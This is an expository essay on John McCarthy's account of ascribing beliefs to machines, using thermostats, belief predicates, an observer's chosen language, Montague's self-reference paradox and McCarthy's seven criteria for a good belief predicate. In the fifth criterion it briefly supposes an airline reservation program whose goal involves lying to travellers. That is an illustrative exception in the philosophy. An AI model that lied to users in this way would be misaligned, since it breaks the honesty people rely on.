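# Ascribing beliefs to machines, animals, organisations and thermostats by means of an external language

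## What it means to ascribe a belief, and why anyone would ascribe one to a machine

To ascribe a belief to something is to say what it takes to be true. People constantly do this with one another, and also with machines. In its leaflet, one electric blanket manufacturer told buyers to put the control near the bed, in a spot neither hotter nor colder than the room. It warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and turn the blanket down, leaving the bed too cold. A control on a window sill in a cold draught would "think" the entire room was cold and overheat the bed.

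John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, quoted this leaflet in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), an article for general readers. He thought the manufacturer was probably right that the word would help some users, and that it could have left out the quotation marks. Four years earlier, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) had worked out when it is appropriate to say that a machine has beliefs and how to define such statements. He proposed that an observer choose a convenient language and specify, for each state of the system, which sentences of that language the system believes, without assuming that the system contains any sentences. He meant this to cover dogs, corporations and computer operating systems as well as thermostats.

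### Belief, proposition, state and predicate

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines belief as "the attitude we have when we regard something as true". This is broader than everyday usage, where "I believe that..." tends to signal either faith or doubt. It also includes beliefs that a person isn't currently thinking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of having a head, which most adults believe they do but rarely think about.

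A belief can be true or false, and a false one is a mistake. Someone who believes it is raining while the sun shines has made an error, unlike someone who only wants it to rain. Beliefs also guide action, though only together with goals. Sydney walked to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it and she wanted one. Without that desire, the same belief would not have led her there.

Many philosophers are functionalists about belief, which means they hold that a state is a belief because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rough list of these causes and effects. Looking at a red shirt in good light produces the belief that it is red. Reflecting on premises one believes produces belief in what plainly follows from them. Believing that an action would bring about a result, and wanting that result, produces an intention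 to act. People typically assert what they believe when conditions favour sincerity.

The blanket control does about half of this. The surrounding air puts it into one condition or another, and that condition changes the heat to keep the bed comfortable. The control draws no conclusions and asserts nothing, but it can be wrong. The manufacturer's warning is about this kind of error, since on the radiator the control goes into the condition that suits a hot room when the room isn't hot. Whether this is enough for belief depends on the theory of belief. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the older literature counted thermostats as believers only on views that identify belief with a pattern of dispositions, meaning tendencies to respond in certain ways in certain circumstances.

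The object of a belief can be taken to be a sentence or the proposition it expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences with the same meaning, and philosophers call what they both express a proposition. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a proposition is. Crawford (2005), in *Propositions*, surveys one theory on which propositions have no internal structure and two on which they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on propositions uses the word for the bearers of truth and falsity, the objects of belief and the meanings of sentences, but David Lewis suspected that such a notion combines conflicting demands. A German edition of the blanket's leaflet would ascribe the same belief to the control in other words, and nothing about the control would make the German report better or worse than the English one. McCarthy wrote his 1979 paper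 as though people and machines believe sentences, and remarked in passing that he had since come to prefer propositions. His argument there works with either.

A system's state is the condition it is in at a given moment, out of all those it could be in. A light switch has two states. A real blanket control has a great many, counting every position of every part, but these fall into three groups when we describe what it believes, corresponding to "too hot", "too cold" and "ok". Describing a state is informative only because it excludes others, so ascribing a belief that every machine has whatever happens conveys nothing. McCarthy therefore allowed a belief to be ascribed only if doing so distinguishes the machine's present state from its past or future ones, from the state it would have been in under other conditions, or from the states of other machines.

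A predicate is an expression that becomes a true or false statement once we specify what it applies to. "Is hot" needs one thing, and "is hotter than" needs two. McCarthy's formal definition treats belief as a two-place predicate that relates a state of the machine to a sentence.

### Belief without consciousness or understanding

The usual first objection to the blanket leaflet is that a control has no mind. McCarthy agreed that it has very little mind. He proposed to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, as far as possible, instead of bundling them into a concept of mind, because the machines he knew had few such qualities and differed in which ones they had. He also said he would not try to answer people who say that a machine must do something further before anyone may speak of its mental qualities, a choice of method that does not refute them.

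A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, which gives some independent support for separating belief from consciousness. McCarthy went further. In the glossary of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he treats awareness as belief in certain sentences, and self-awareness as belief in sentences about oneself. Self-awareness comes in several kinds. The most primitive is having a substantial set of things one can nearly always sense or control, such as the positions of one's joints. A more advanced system has a term for itself in its language and treats itself as one persisting object among others. Beyond that, it regards itself as one actor among others, and at the highest level he lists, it applies words like "believes" and "wants" to itself. The thermostat has no term for itself and no beliefs about its beliefs. None of these levels concerns whether the system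 has felt experience, so they offer no answer to a reader who thinks belief requires it.

We can ascribe a belief to something that doesn't understand the words we use to report the belief. Suppose an infant reaches behind a screen for some food. Her mother can say that the infant thinks the food is behind the screen, even if the infant has never learned the word "screen". McCarthy likewise said that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, but saw no need to claim that it understands the concept "too cold".

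### Legitimate, useful, required

McCarthy distinguished between whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate, useful or logically required. It is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it. It is perhaps never logically required, even for humans, since in principle one might describe a person completely without the word "belief". In practice, though, saying reasonably briefly what one knows about a machine's state may require mental terms, or terms with the same structure under other names.

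Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat passes the test of legitimacy but is not very useful, as McCarthy admitted, because one can understand a simple thermostat perfectly well without doing so. He insisted on the ascription partly, he said, to provoke people who regard all such talk as sloppy. The philosopher John Searle rejected it. In *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), a draft from the same summer as the blanket article, McCarthy compared leaving out the easy cases to starting the number system at two, on the grounds that nobody needs to count nothing or one thing. Mathematicians found that the system works best with zero and one included. The comparison explains why a theory of belief might include thermostats, but it gives no reason to accept the theory. Someone who thinks that only much more complex systems have beliefs will say that the series starts later.

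In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy called it silly to shout "This terminal hates me!" and bash the terminal. He thought ascribing human characteristics to something that isn't human was a good idea when it conveyed what one could not convey as conveniently in another way. The companion draft, *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines*, has a stricter rule that one should ascribe no more mental qualities to a machine than its structure and behaviour warrant. Complexity alone doesn't warrant any. A car is more complicated than a thermostat, but a note in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* points out that it is hard to find beliefs or goals to ascribe to a car.

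### The stuck valve

McCarthy's best everyday example came from his own house. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs signalled a central system to turn the flow of hot water to each area on or off, and another thermostat, on the central hot water reservoir, controlled the furnace. One day it was too hot upstairs. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. As McCarthy tells it, the actual cause was that the downstairs controller had *tried* to turn off the flow of water but *couldn't*, because the valve had stuck.

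The mental words help the plumber locate the fault. He checks the parts that sense temperature if told "it believes the wrong thing", and the parts that act if told "it tried and couldn't". A sceptic can reply that "the sensor reads wrong" and "the valve has jammed" would guide him just as well and are simpler, which is a fair objection in this house.

The reply works less well as the machine gets more complicated. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* McCarthy imagined a climate controller that knows each family member's preferences, detects who is in the room, and makes compromises using a formula for social rank. The details are in a technical appendix that nobody reads. A person in an uncomfortable room might suppose that the controller is trying to do the right thing but can't because the valve is stuck, in which case it ought to complain. She might also suppose that it ranks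 Grandpa higher and is keeping the room hot in case he comes in, that it has mistaken her for Grandpa, or that it has forgotten what she likes. A child could understand these hypotheses and act on them, by asking someone to tell the controller that Grandpa isn't here. Without reading the appendix, the person couldn't explain the controller's behaviour in physical terms instead.

### Six reasons to ascribe beliefs to a program one can read

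An obvious reason to ascribe beliefs to something is that we don't know how it works. McCarthy therefore considered a program whose complete listing the observer has, where this reason looks weakest. The listing determines what the program will do in any environment, and anyone could find out by simulating the program and the environment together, without the concept of belief. He still gave six reasons for using the concept, which the house can illustrate even though it is not a program.

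1. Knowing the program is different from knowing its current state, which an observer usually can't see. Someone in the hot bedroom knows what each controller is for and has no view of the contacts inside it. What she can find out may go most easily into words like "it believes the water is too cold".

2. Simulation may be hopeless in practice. It may run a billion times too slowly, or the observer may lack the starting conditions and laws of the environment. Simulating the house would take the weather, the walls and who left which door open, whereas anyone can work out in her head what a controller will do if it believes the room is too cold.

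3. Beliefs support general statements that no finite number of simulations could establish. "When the thermostat believes the room is too cold, it calls for heat" covers every winter.

4. The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing. (For a thermostat this hardly applies, since the mechanism is easy too.)

5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with repairs. One can often diagnose a fault as a false belief first, and then look into the machinery only far enough to see how it represents that belief and what caused it.

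6. A difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe. McCarthy's heating system could not shut off the water and had no knowledge that it couldn't. A better one would know whether its attempted actions had succeeded, and would report failures and adapt to them. His family adapted by switching everything off until the house had cooled and then letting both floors warm up together, which the old system was physically capable of doing without, as he put it, the knowledge or the will.

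The fifth reason led McCarthy to ask whether a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He wanted to say yes, because ascribing the knowledge could help with the repair. But the thermostat's state no longer causes anything, and guiding action was supposed to be half of what makes a state a belief. He answered that people may think of it as a broken temperature control system, although they could also think of it as a collection of parts. Under the first description, it makes sense to ask what the state would do if the wires were intact.

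McCarthy acknowledged that all six reasons come from limits on what observers can find out and work out. He suspected that the same limits explain why people describe systems at higher levels of organisation in general. For example, a designer who works with logic gates can usually ignore the transistors, and a programmer can ignore the gates. The higher level in a computer is complete, so nobody needs to consult the circuits to determine a program's result. Descriptions of human beliefs or a society's goals are always incomplete, and knowing them never fully predicts behaviour, even if the underlying physics is determinate.

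McCarthy also had an engineering reason, which is that programs themselves must ascribe knowledge to people and other machines. A program that plans trips has to work out what travel agents and airline reservation computers know, but it can't inspect the inside of either. The better it gets at interpreting what they tell it, the less it needs to know about how they store their information, and the more its ascriptions will resemble those that people make about each other.

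### Sentences for systems that have none

Every one of these reports uses a sentence. "The room is too hot" has a subject, a verb and an adjective, and a speaker can recombine its words to make "The water is too hot" or "The room is too small". A simple thermostat need not have any part that corresponds to the word "room", and it has no parts that recombine as words do. McCarthy accepted this, writing that the internal structure of the sentence "is a part of our language, not its". But if the structure belongs to the describer, so does the choice of sentence. The leaflet could as well have said that the control thinks the air around it is hot. On the radiator that belief would be true, while the one the manufacturer ascribed is false. Anyone who ascribes beliefs to a system without sentences therefore needs a way to decide which sentences go with which of its states, and a standard for judging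 one choice better than another.

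## The belief predicate and the language chosen for it

McCarthy paired sentences with states using a predicate B(s,p), where s is a state of the machine and p is a sentence of some language L. B(s,p) is true if and only if the observer takes the machine to believe p when it is in state s. Bel(s) is the set of all sentences that the machine believes in state s according to a given B. The observer picks L for her own convenience, and the machine need not use or store it.

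An observer who knows a machine's structure can write out its belief predicate B state by state. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy calls the result an ad hoc first-order structural definition. It is structural because it is based on the machine's state instead of its behaviour, ad hoc because it may work only for this machine, and first-order because it refers only to states and sentences, not to other predicates.

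### A thermostat set to 70 °F

McCarthy's simplest case is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the temperature is one degree below the setting, turns it off when the temperature is one degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. With the dial at 70 °F, the thresholds are 69 and 71. Three states matter, and L needs only three sentences. In this table, "yes" means B(s,p) is true.

| State | Sensor reading | "The room is too cold" | "The room is OK" | "The room is too hot" | Message to the furnace |
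|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 69 °F or below | yes | no | no | too cold |
| s₂ | between 69 and 71 °F | no | yes | no | none |
| s₃ | 71 °F or above | no | no | yes | too hot |

Bel(s₁) therefore has one member, "The room is too cold". McCarthy also ascribed one goal to the thermostat, that the room should be OK, and the messages in the last column serve that goal.

The table leaves out some facts, including whether the furnace is running. When a cold room warms up, the furnace stays on until the temperature reaches 71, so it is on as the room passes 70. When a hot room cools down, the furnace stays off until 69, so it is off as the room passes 70. The thermostat is in s₂ both times, so Bel(s₂) is the same whether the furnace is on or off. McCarthy accepted this and ascribed no beliefs to the thermostat about whether the heat is on, the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo.

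Each of the nine cells can hold "yes" or "no", so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible tables. In one, the thermostat believes all three sentences in every state. Another swaps hot and cold. The definition of B allows all 512, and McCarthy said only that he assigned the beliefs "in the obvious way". The reasons for preferring the obvious table have to come from separate criteria for a good B.

### The dial and the candle

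McCarthy also described a slightly more complex predicate for the same device, under which the thermostat has one belief about the current temperature and another about what it should be. A state is now a pair of numbers, the sensor reading and the dial setting. If the sensor reads 66 and the dial is at 70, Bel(s) contains "The temperature is 66 °F" and "The temperature should be 70 °F". This predicate needs a much larger table than the simple one, which covered three sentences and three states. If both scales run from 50 to 90 in whole degrees, L has 82 sentences and the thermostat has 1,681 states.

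McCarthy wasn't sure which predicate was better, but said that anyone who wanted to consider errors in the thermometer would need beliefs about what the temperature is. He gave an example of such an error in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). One might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and that it will then turn off the furnace. Suppose the room is at 66 °F and the candle warms the sensor to 80. According to the simple predicate, the thermostat is in s₃ and believes "The room is too hot". That is false, since 66 is below even the lower threshold, and the furnace stays off in a room that needs heat. According to the richer predicate, the false belief is "The temperature is 80 °F". The other belief, that the temperature should be 70, matches the dial setting.

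If someone removes the candle and turns the dial down to 55, the sensor correctly reads 66. This is well above the new setting, so the thermostat again goes into its "too hot" state and the furnace stays off. The simple predicate ascribes the same belief as it did with the candle. The richer one separates the two cases, because it now ascribes a correct belief about the temperature and a different belief about what the temperature should be. The difference matters to someone shivering in the room, who should remove the candle in the first case and turn up the dial in the second.

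The thermostat by the candle has a false belief only if the sentences of L, the language used to express its beliefs, are about the temperature of the room rather than that of the air touching the sensor. The same is true of the blanket control on the radiator.

### Where the system ends

The table easily handles the thermostat with severed wires, which McCarthy wanted to go on describing as knowing whether the room is too cold. Suppose that the room is at 66 °F, there is no candle, and someone has cut the wires to the furnace. The thermostat is in s₁. The table refers only to the thermostat's own states, so B(s₁, "The room is too cold") is still true. The thermostat has a true belief and sends the right message, and the fault lies outside it.

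This treats the box on the wall as the whole machine. If an observer also counts the wires and the furnace as parts, the machine has states the table doesn't cover, in which the sensor is cold, the wires are cut and the furnace is off. She might say that in these states the system believes the room is too cold and can't do anything about it, as with McCarthy's stuck valve. Or she might say that a sensor and a furnace with nothing connecting them are no longer one system, so there is nothing to have the belief. All these descriptions agree about the wires and the temperatures but differ over what M is, which the observer has to settle before she can define B for it.

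McCarthy's appeal to repair is a reason to draw the boundary in a particular place when repairing the system. An electrician collecting scrap has no use for that boundary, and nothing in the definition of B implies that he is mistaken.

### Believing "too cold" without the concept

In the simple table, "The room is too cold" works as a single label. The observer could replace the three sentences with the letters X, Y and Z, plus a note on what each means, and the table would work just as well. A person who has the concept "too cold" can apply it to soup, bathwater or a room she is only imagining. The thermostat has three states, and the observer has used them all for one room. No state is left for "The soup is too cold", and no part of the thermostat plays the same role for that sentence as for the one about the room. McCarthy could therefore ascribe the belief without ascribing the concept.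 The richer predicate comes a little closer to concepts, because the reading and the setting can vary separately, but this leaves open how far the structure of a sentence reflects anything in the machine.

### English, French or logic

McCarthy allowed L to differ from the language the observer uses for all her other statements. An observer writing in English could systematically use French sentences as the objects of belief, and report that the thermostat believes "La pièce est trop froide". She could also use formulas of logic, since any language with three suitable sentences gives the same table.

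The philosopher W. V. Quine had made a similar proposal in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), which was to replace "w believes that..." with "w believes-true S", where S is a sentence in quotation marks. He stressed that w need not speak the language of the quotation, or any language. One could even describe a mouse's fear of a cat as the mouse fearing true a certain English sentence. He called this "unnatural without being therefore wrong", and compared it to describing a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise, even though there were no clocks at the time.

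Quine also explained why a report of this kind has to specify a language. The same string of letters might be a sentence in two languages and mean something different in each, as "gift" means a present in English and "Gift" means poison in German. The full form is therefore "w believes-true S in L". McCarthy's notation omits L, which is harmless as long as the observer uses one language throughout the table.

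An older objection is harder to answer. In 1947 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap analysed "John believes that snow is white" as a relation between John and the sentence "snow is white". According to *Against Disquotation*, the logician Alonzo Church replied in 1950 with an argument from translation, which also applies to the thermostat. Suppose we translate "The thermostat believes 'The room is too cold'" into German but leave the quoted sentence in English, as translators do when a text is about particular words. A German reader who knows no English would learn that the thermostat stands in some relation to a string of foreign words. From a German translation of "The thermostat believes that the room is too cold", she would learn what the thermostat believes. The two German reports differ in meaning, so presumably the two English ones do too.

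This would be a serious problem if B(s,p) were meant to analyse the meaning of the English word "believes". It matters much less if B is a tool for recording what an observer knows about a machine, because the observer chooses an L she understands.

### Sentences, operators and propositions

Church's argument is one reason to treat the objects of belief as something other than sentences. McCarthy called his 1979 discussion neutral between sentences, propositions and modal operators. A modal operator attaches to a whole sentence to make a new one, as "not" does, so "the thermostat believes that" can go in front of "the room is too cold" without quotation marks or a named object of belief.

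The options have to get right which conclusions follow from a report. In *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions* (1979), a companion paper, McCarthy illustrated this with telephone numbers. Mike and Mary have the same number, so if Pat dialled Mike's number, Pat dialled Mary's. But if Pat *knows* Mike's number, it doesn't follow that Pat knows Mary's, since Pat may not know that they share a telephone. Ordinary logic lets us replace any expression with another that stands for the same thing, and here doing so can turn a truth into a falsehood. Quotation marks and modal operators both deal with this by restricting when such replacements are allowed.

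McCarthy preferred to leave the logic unchanged and add concepts to the objects it covers. In his notation, *mike* is the man and *Mike* is the concept of him. Mike's telephone number and the concept of Mike's telephone number also have separate terms. Dialling relates Pat to the number, while knowing relates Pat to the concept. The concept of Mary's telephone number is a different one, so Pat's knowing Mike's number does not imply that Pat knows Mary's, even if the two numbers are the same. Propositions are concepts that can be true or false. McCarthy declined to say what concepts are, and told any reader who was nervous about this that "he will have to remain nervous". He wanted a formal structure that a program could use to reason about who knows what.

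The scheme also lets the describer choose concepts that suit the creature. To express "Lassie knows the location of all her puppies", McCarthy introduced one function that maps a puppy to a dog's concept of it, and another that maps that concept to a dog's concept of the puppy's location. We can base the axioms for these functions on what we think dogs know.

### The restriction Montague made necessary

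McCarthy thought that the best choice of L for work in artificial intelligence might be a part of the observer's own "outer" language, restricted to avoid certain paradoxes of self-reference that the logician Richard Montague published in 1963.

The trouble arises when L contains sentences about what the machine knows or believes. A language that can express some arithmetic can code its own sentences as numbers, and Kurt Gödel's methods then yield a sentence that is, in effect, about itself. One such sentence, D, is provably equivalent to "The machine does not know D". If whatever the machine knows is true, and the machine knows everything that we can prove, a contradiction follows in four steps.

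1. D is true if and only if the machine does not know D.
2. Suppose that the machine knows D. Then D is true, and by step 1 the machine does not know it. The supposition contradicts itself, so the machine does not know D.
3. It follows from steps 1 and 2 that D is true, and we have now proved it.
4. The machine knows everything that we can prove, so it knows D. This contradicts step 2.

This version of the argument does not apply to B(s,p), which is about belief. Step 2 assumed that what the machine knows is true, but the candle example shows that what it believes can be false. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) recounts that in 1980, a year after McCarthy's paper, Richmond Thomason published a similar result that does apply to belief. It concerns an idealised believer who believes everything that follows from its beliefs and meets some other plausible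 conditions. If belief is a predicate of sentences, such a believer cannot consistently believe even a very weak theory of arithmetic.

The three-sentence L is safe, since none of its sentences mentions belief or numbers. The restriction matters for the programs McCarthy hoped to build, because he wanted to ascribe beliefs such as a program's belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston. He therefore couldn't ban the word "believes" from L. He didn't say exactly what the restriction should be. One standard way is to sort sentences into levels and let each sentence refer only to beliefs in sentences from lower levels. This allows the sentence about Boston but excludes D, which can't be assigned to any level.

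Montague's result persuaded many researchers to represent belief with modal operators, which apply to sentences without naming them, so a sentence like D can't easily arise. Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, argued that this was an overreaction. He showed that modal treatments are no safer once they too can express self-reference, and that belief can be treated consistently as a predicate of sentences. If he is right, McCarthy can still use sentences despite Montague's result, but has reason to be careful about what goes into L.

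### States instead of behaviour

Under a behavioural definition, a thermostat believes the room is too cold if it acts, or is disposed to act, in a certain way. The two kinds of definition nearly coincide for something this simple. But someone watching only the furnace sees it running at both 68 °F and 70 °F as the room warms, while the beliefs in the table differ between those two moments. A behaviourist can reply that the thermostat's dispositions also differ, because if someone switched the furnace off by hand, the thermostat would call for heat at 68 °F but not at 70 °F.

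McCarthy thought that replies of this kind could deal with particular difficulties but would still seem vague. One quality can keep another from showing in behaviour. He gave the example that "I may think you are thick-headed" but be too polite to say so. He also imagined a determined behaviourist trying to understand a computer. The behaviourist would fail if he tried to define each feature separately by what the machine does. He would have to suppose all at once that it has a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control structure and means of input and output, and then test the predictions that follow from the whole supposition. McCarthy's decisive argument was that programmers design certain mental qualities into a program to get the behaviour they want, but other qualities might have produced the same behaviour, and sometimes the program fails to produce it.

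McCarthy supported this by quoting a passage by Carnap entitled "The Concept of Intension for a Robot". The passage comes from *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (Carnap, 1955), which defends the idea that what a speaker means by a word can be tested scientifically. A word's intension for a speaker is roughly the condition a thing must meet before the speaker will apply the word to it. Carnap imagined two linguists studying a German speaker called Karl. One writes in his dictionary that "Pferd" means "horse", and the other writes that it means "horse or unicorn". There are no unicorns, so no actual animal can show which entry is right, and the linguists have to ask Karl about possible cases by describing a unicorn or showing him a picture of one.

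Carnap distinguished two ways to find out whether something has a disposition. To learn how fast a car can accelerate at 10 miles per hour, you can drive it or study the motor and calculate. Nobody in 1955 could do the calculation for Karl's nervous system, so Carnap replaced him with a robot and supposed that the investigator had its blueprint. The robot has one input for looking at objects, a second for descriptions and a third for the word in question. It responds with yes, no or an abstention. The investigator can feed it examples and note the responses, or use the blueprint to work out how it would respond to any input, even something that doesn't exist, such as a unicorn. Carnap judged the second method more powerful because it can supply a general answer and sometimes a complete one.

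The passage only partly supports McCarthy. Carnap treated the blueprint as a better way to find out about a disposition, but he still held that having the intension consisted in the disposition to respond. McCarthy went further and defined belief by the state itself. Carnap's robot also has its own language, and the investigator is trying to learn what its words mean to it. The thermostat has no language, so although its blueprint determines when it will send each message, the observer has to supply the sentences used to ascribe beliefs to it.

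### Why one definition won't cover every machine

Writing out B for one thermostat takes a few minutes. A general first-order definition would define a single predicate B(W,M,s,p), true whenever machine M in world W believes p in state s. It would have to work for thermostats, dogs and airline reservation computers. McCarthy did not see how to give such a definition and wrote, "I think it is impossible."

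Defining belief in general looks hopeless because the same physical state can go with different beliefs, and different states with the same belief. A closed electrical contact might go with "The room is too cold" in a heater control and with "The room is too hot" in an air conditioner control. If someone moves the heater control to a water tank, the same contact goes with a sentence about water. Other thermostats have no contact and keep a number in a memory chip. McCarthy noted that across the class of possible thermostats, the ascribed beliefs stay much more constant than the mechanisms for measuring and representing temperature. A list of physical conditions for believing that the room is too cold would therefore need a new entry for every new design. A general definition may still be possible, since it can mention W and M, and a sufficiently clever one might take all these differences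 into account.

McCarthy instead used what he called a second-order structural definition, written β(W,M,B), which is true when B is a good belief predicate for machine M in world W. In a note, he credited the philosopher Hilary Putnam with proposing a similar kind of definition for psychological terms in 1970. Using β, one can give a single definition of belief for all machines: a machine in state s believes p if and only if every reasonably good B for that machine makes B(s,p) true. This definition ranges over predicates, but a first-order definition may range only over things such as states and sentences. Whether belief has a general first-order definition therefore depends on whether one can restate this one without mentioning other predicates.

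McCarthy had no proof that belief can't be given a first-order definition. He thought there should be a theorem of mathematical logic showing that some second-order definitions don't reduce to first-order ones, along with further theorems describing which of them do. Only the further theorems could settle the matter for belief, and applying them would require an exact statement of β, which McCarthy did not have. He thought the criteria in β could become somewhat more precise but should stay rather vague. He also conjectured that many informal arguments against reducing mental concepts to physics would turn out to be sketches of arguments that those concepts need second-order definitions. If so, a philosopher could accept that belief has no first-order definition in physical terms and still hold that a thermostat's beliefs depend only on its physical state and its surroundings.

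For McCarthy, a good belief predicate B ascribes the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, whether or not they are true. If a candle heats a thermostat's sensor in a cold room, ascribing the belief that the room is too cold would match the room but give a worse account of the thermostat.

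## What makes one belief predicate better than another

An observer can fill in the thermostat's table in 512 ways, and β(W,M,B) has to separate the good tables from the bad ones. It evaluates a table as a whole, because whether one cell looks right depends on the others. If an observer swaps hot and cold, the thermostat believes at 66 °F that the room is too hot, yet it calls for heat, which makes no sense if its goal is a comfortable room. She could make sense of the call for heat by ascribing the goal of an uncomfortable room instead. But at 70 °F the thermostat would then believe that the room is OK and do nothing, which is odd given that goal. McCarthy suggested in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that beliefs and goals may need to be treated together.

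β works only as a filter. McCarthy pointed out that a definition of this kind can't guarantee that any predicate will pass, or that only one will.

### The seven criteria

McCarthy listed seven criteria for Bel(s), the set of sentences that the machine believes in state s. He phrased most of them as preferences and gave them no weights.

1. Obvious consequences. Bel(s) should contain enough of the obvious consequences of its members. It can't contain all the consequences, because "The room is too cold" implies "The room is too cold or it is Tuesday", and there is no end to sentences like that.

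2. Reasonable change. New beliefs should follow from old ones, or be plausible in the light of them, or come in from outside as observations or as messages in some language. The set shouldn't change too rapidly.

3. Consistency. A set of sentences either contradicts itself or doesn't, but McCarthy expected that observers would sometimes have to ascribe contradictory beliefs to people and machines. He wanted the contradictions to leave areas of consistency, especially among beliefs that depend only on logic or the meanings of words.

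4. Rational action. Some beliefs can express goals, in the form "It would be good if...". The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and a predicate is better the more behaviour it explains in this way. Where reasonable, changes inside the machine should also count as changes in belief.

5. Assertions. If a reservation program tells a traveller that the flight to Boston is full, "The flight is full" should be among its beliefs. The exception is a program with a goal that involves lying, perhaps because the airline is saving the last seats for someone else.

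6. Introspective beliefs. An observer will sometimes want to ascribe beliefs about the machine's own knowledge, such as that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston, or even that it doesn't know what it wants. This is more a permission than a test.

7. Economy. The fewer beliefs a predicate ascribes and the less they change, the better, as long as it still accounts for the machine's behaviour and internal changes. A predicate that covers a family of machines is also better than one that covers a single machine.

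### Three predicates for one thermostat

B₁ is the simple three-sentence predicate for the thermostat set to 70 °F. B₂ adds "Wellington won at Waterloo" to B₁ in every state. B₃ adds negations to B₁, so when it ascribes the belief that the room is too cold, it also ascribes the beliefs that the room is not too hot and not OK. It treats the other two states the same way.

| Criterion | B₁ (basic) | B₂ (with Waterloo) | B₃ (with negations) |
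|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | omits "The room is not too hot" and the like | omits the same sentences | includes them |
| Reasonable change | beliefs follow the sensor | same, but one belief never changes | beliefs follow the sensor |
| Consistency | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Rational action | explains every message | explains the same messages | explains the same messages |
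| Assertions | messages match beliefs | messages match beliefs | messages match beliefs |
| Introspective beliefs | none | none | none |
| Economy | one belief per state | two | three |

Only economy clearly counts against B₂. One might complain that no observation ever brought the thermostat news of Waterloo, but the criterion of reasonable change is about new beliefs, and this one is never new. Nor does it matter that Wellington really won, since "Napoleon won at Waterloo" would score just as well. McCarthy's economy rule settles the matter. Whatever B₁ ascribes, B₂ ascribes too, but not the other way round:

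∀s ∀p (B₁(s,p) ⊃ B₂(s,p)), but not conversely.

(The sign ⊃ means "implies".) B₁ accounts for every state change and output that B₂ does, so B₁ is better.

A belief that never changes can still help explain behaviour. If the observer writes the thermostat's goal as the belief "It would be good if the room were OK", the thermostat holds that belief in every state. Without it, the thermostat's other beliefs would not explain why it should call for heat when it believes the room is too cold.

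By the same rule, B₁ is better than B₃. B₃ also changes more, since it drops two beliefs and gains two when the room warms from too cold to OK, while B₁ drops one and gains one. But B₃ is better by the criterion of obvious consequences, because someone who thought that a room was too cold but had no view on whether it was too hot would seem not to understand the words.

McCarthy didn't say which criterion should take priority. In practice he chose economy, since he ascribed only the three sentences. He also called the thermostat's beliefs independent of one another, which is right in pure logic. "The room is not too hot" follows from "The room is too cold" only with the premise that no room is both, and an observer who ascribed that premise to the thermostat would be adding another belief. Economy seems the better criterion here because nothing the thermostat does depends on the negations.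 If a program drew the conclusion and acted on it, the extra belief would help explain its behaviour, and both criteria would favour including it.

Economy also rules out ascribing beliefs to stones. The empty predicate ascribes no beliefs in any state, so its ascriptions are included in those of every other predicate. If a stone never changes or does anything, the empty predicate leaves no changes or outputs unexplained, so it is better than every other predicate.

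This argument depends on what "accounts for" means. Physics accounts for the thermostat's messages without any beliefs, so if a physical account were enough, the empty predicate would be best for thermostats too, and for people. The account therefore has to use beliefs and goals. A stone lying in the sun is then a harder case, because it does change, and the fourth criterion is to treat internal changes as changes in belief where reasonable. McCarthy's claim covers only stones "that don't change and don't behave". He could say that the belief "It is sunny" would explain nothing about the warm stone, whatever goal we ascribed to it.

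### What all the good predicates agree on

Under McCarthy's rule, a machine believes only what every reasonably good predicate ascribes to it. If B₁, B₂ and B₃ all count as reasonably good, the only belief they share in a cold room is "The room is too cold", so the rule excludes the Waterloo belief and the negations. An overgenerous predicate therefore does no harm, but a sparse one can exclude too many beliefs. If the empty predicate also counted as reasonably good, the thermostat would believe nothing.

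If no predicate is reasonably good, "every reasonably good predicate ascribes p" is true for any p, because there is no reasonably good predicate that fails to ascribe it. The system would then believe everything, so the rule needs an extra clause requiring at least one reasonably good predicate.

The rule also has a problem with the richer predicate, which ascribes "The temperature is 66 °F" and "The temperature should be 70 °F" where B₁ ascribes "The room is too cold". The two sets have no sentence in common, so if both predicates are reasonably good, the rule leaves the thermostat with no beliefs, although either predicate alone would give it some. If the richer predicate also ascribes the obvious consequence of its two beliefs, that the room is too cold, then both predicates ascribe that sentence and the thermostat believes it. So the criterion that beliefs should include their obvious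 consequences, which economy outweighed in the case of the negations, is needed here to let a coarse description and a fine one agree.

### Approximate theories

McCarthy thought that many useful concepts never get a finished definition that would replace phrases like "reasonably good". In everyday matters they work well enough, but *Notes on Approximate Theories* (McCarthy, 1980) observes that they "seem to dissolve when examined closely". His favourite example in later work was a mountain. *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* points out that Everest was definitely first climbed in 1953, even though nobody has settled exactly which rocks and ice belong to it. For belief, *Ascriptionism* (McCarthy, 1983) advises against looking for a sentence of the form "P believes p if and only if...". A child who says that Fido thinks the bone is in her left hand has no such rule, and two people's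 rules might differ.

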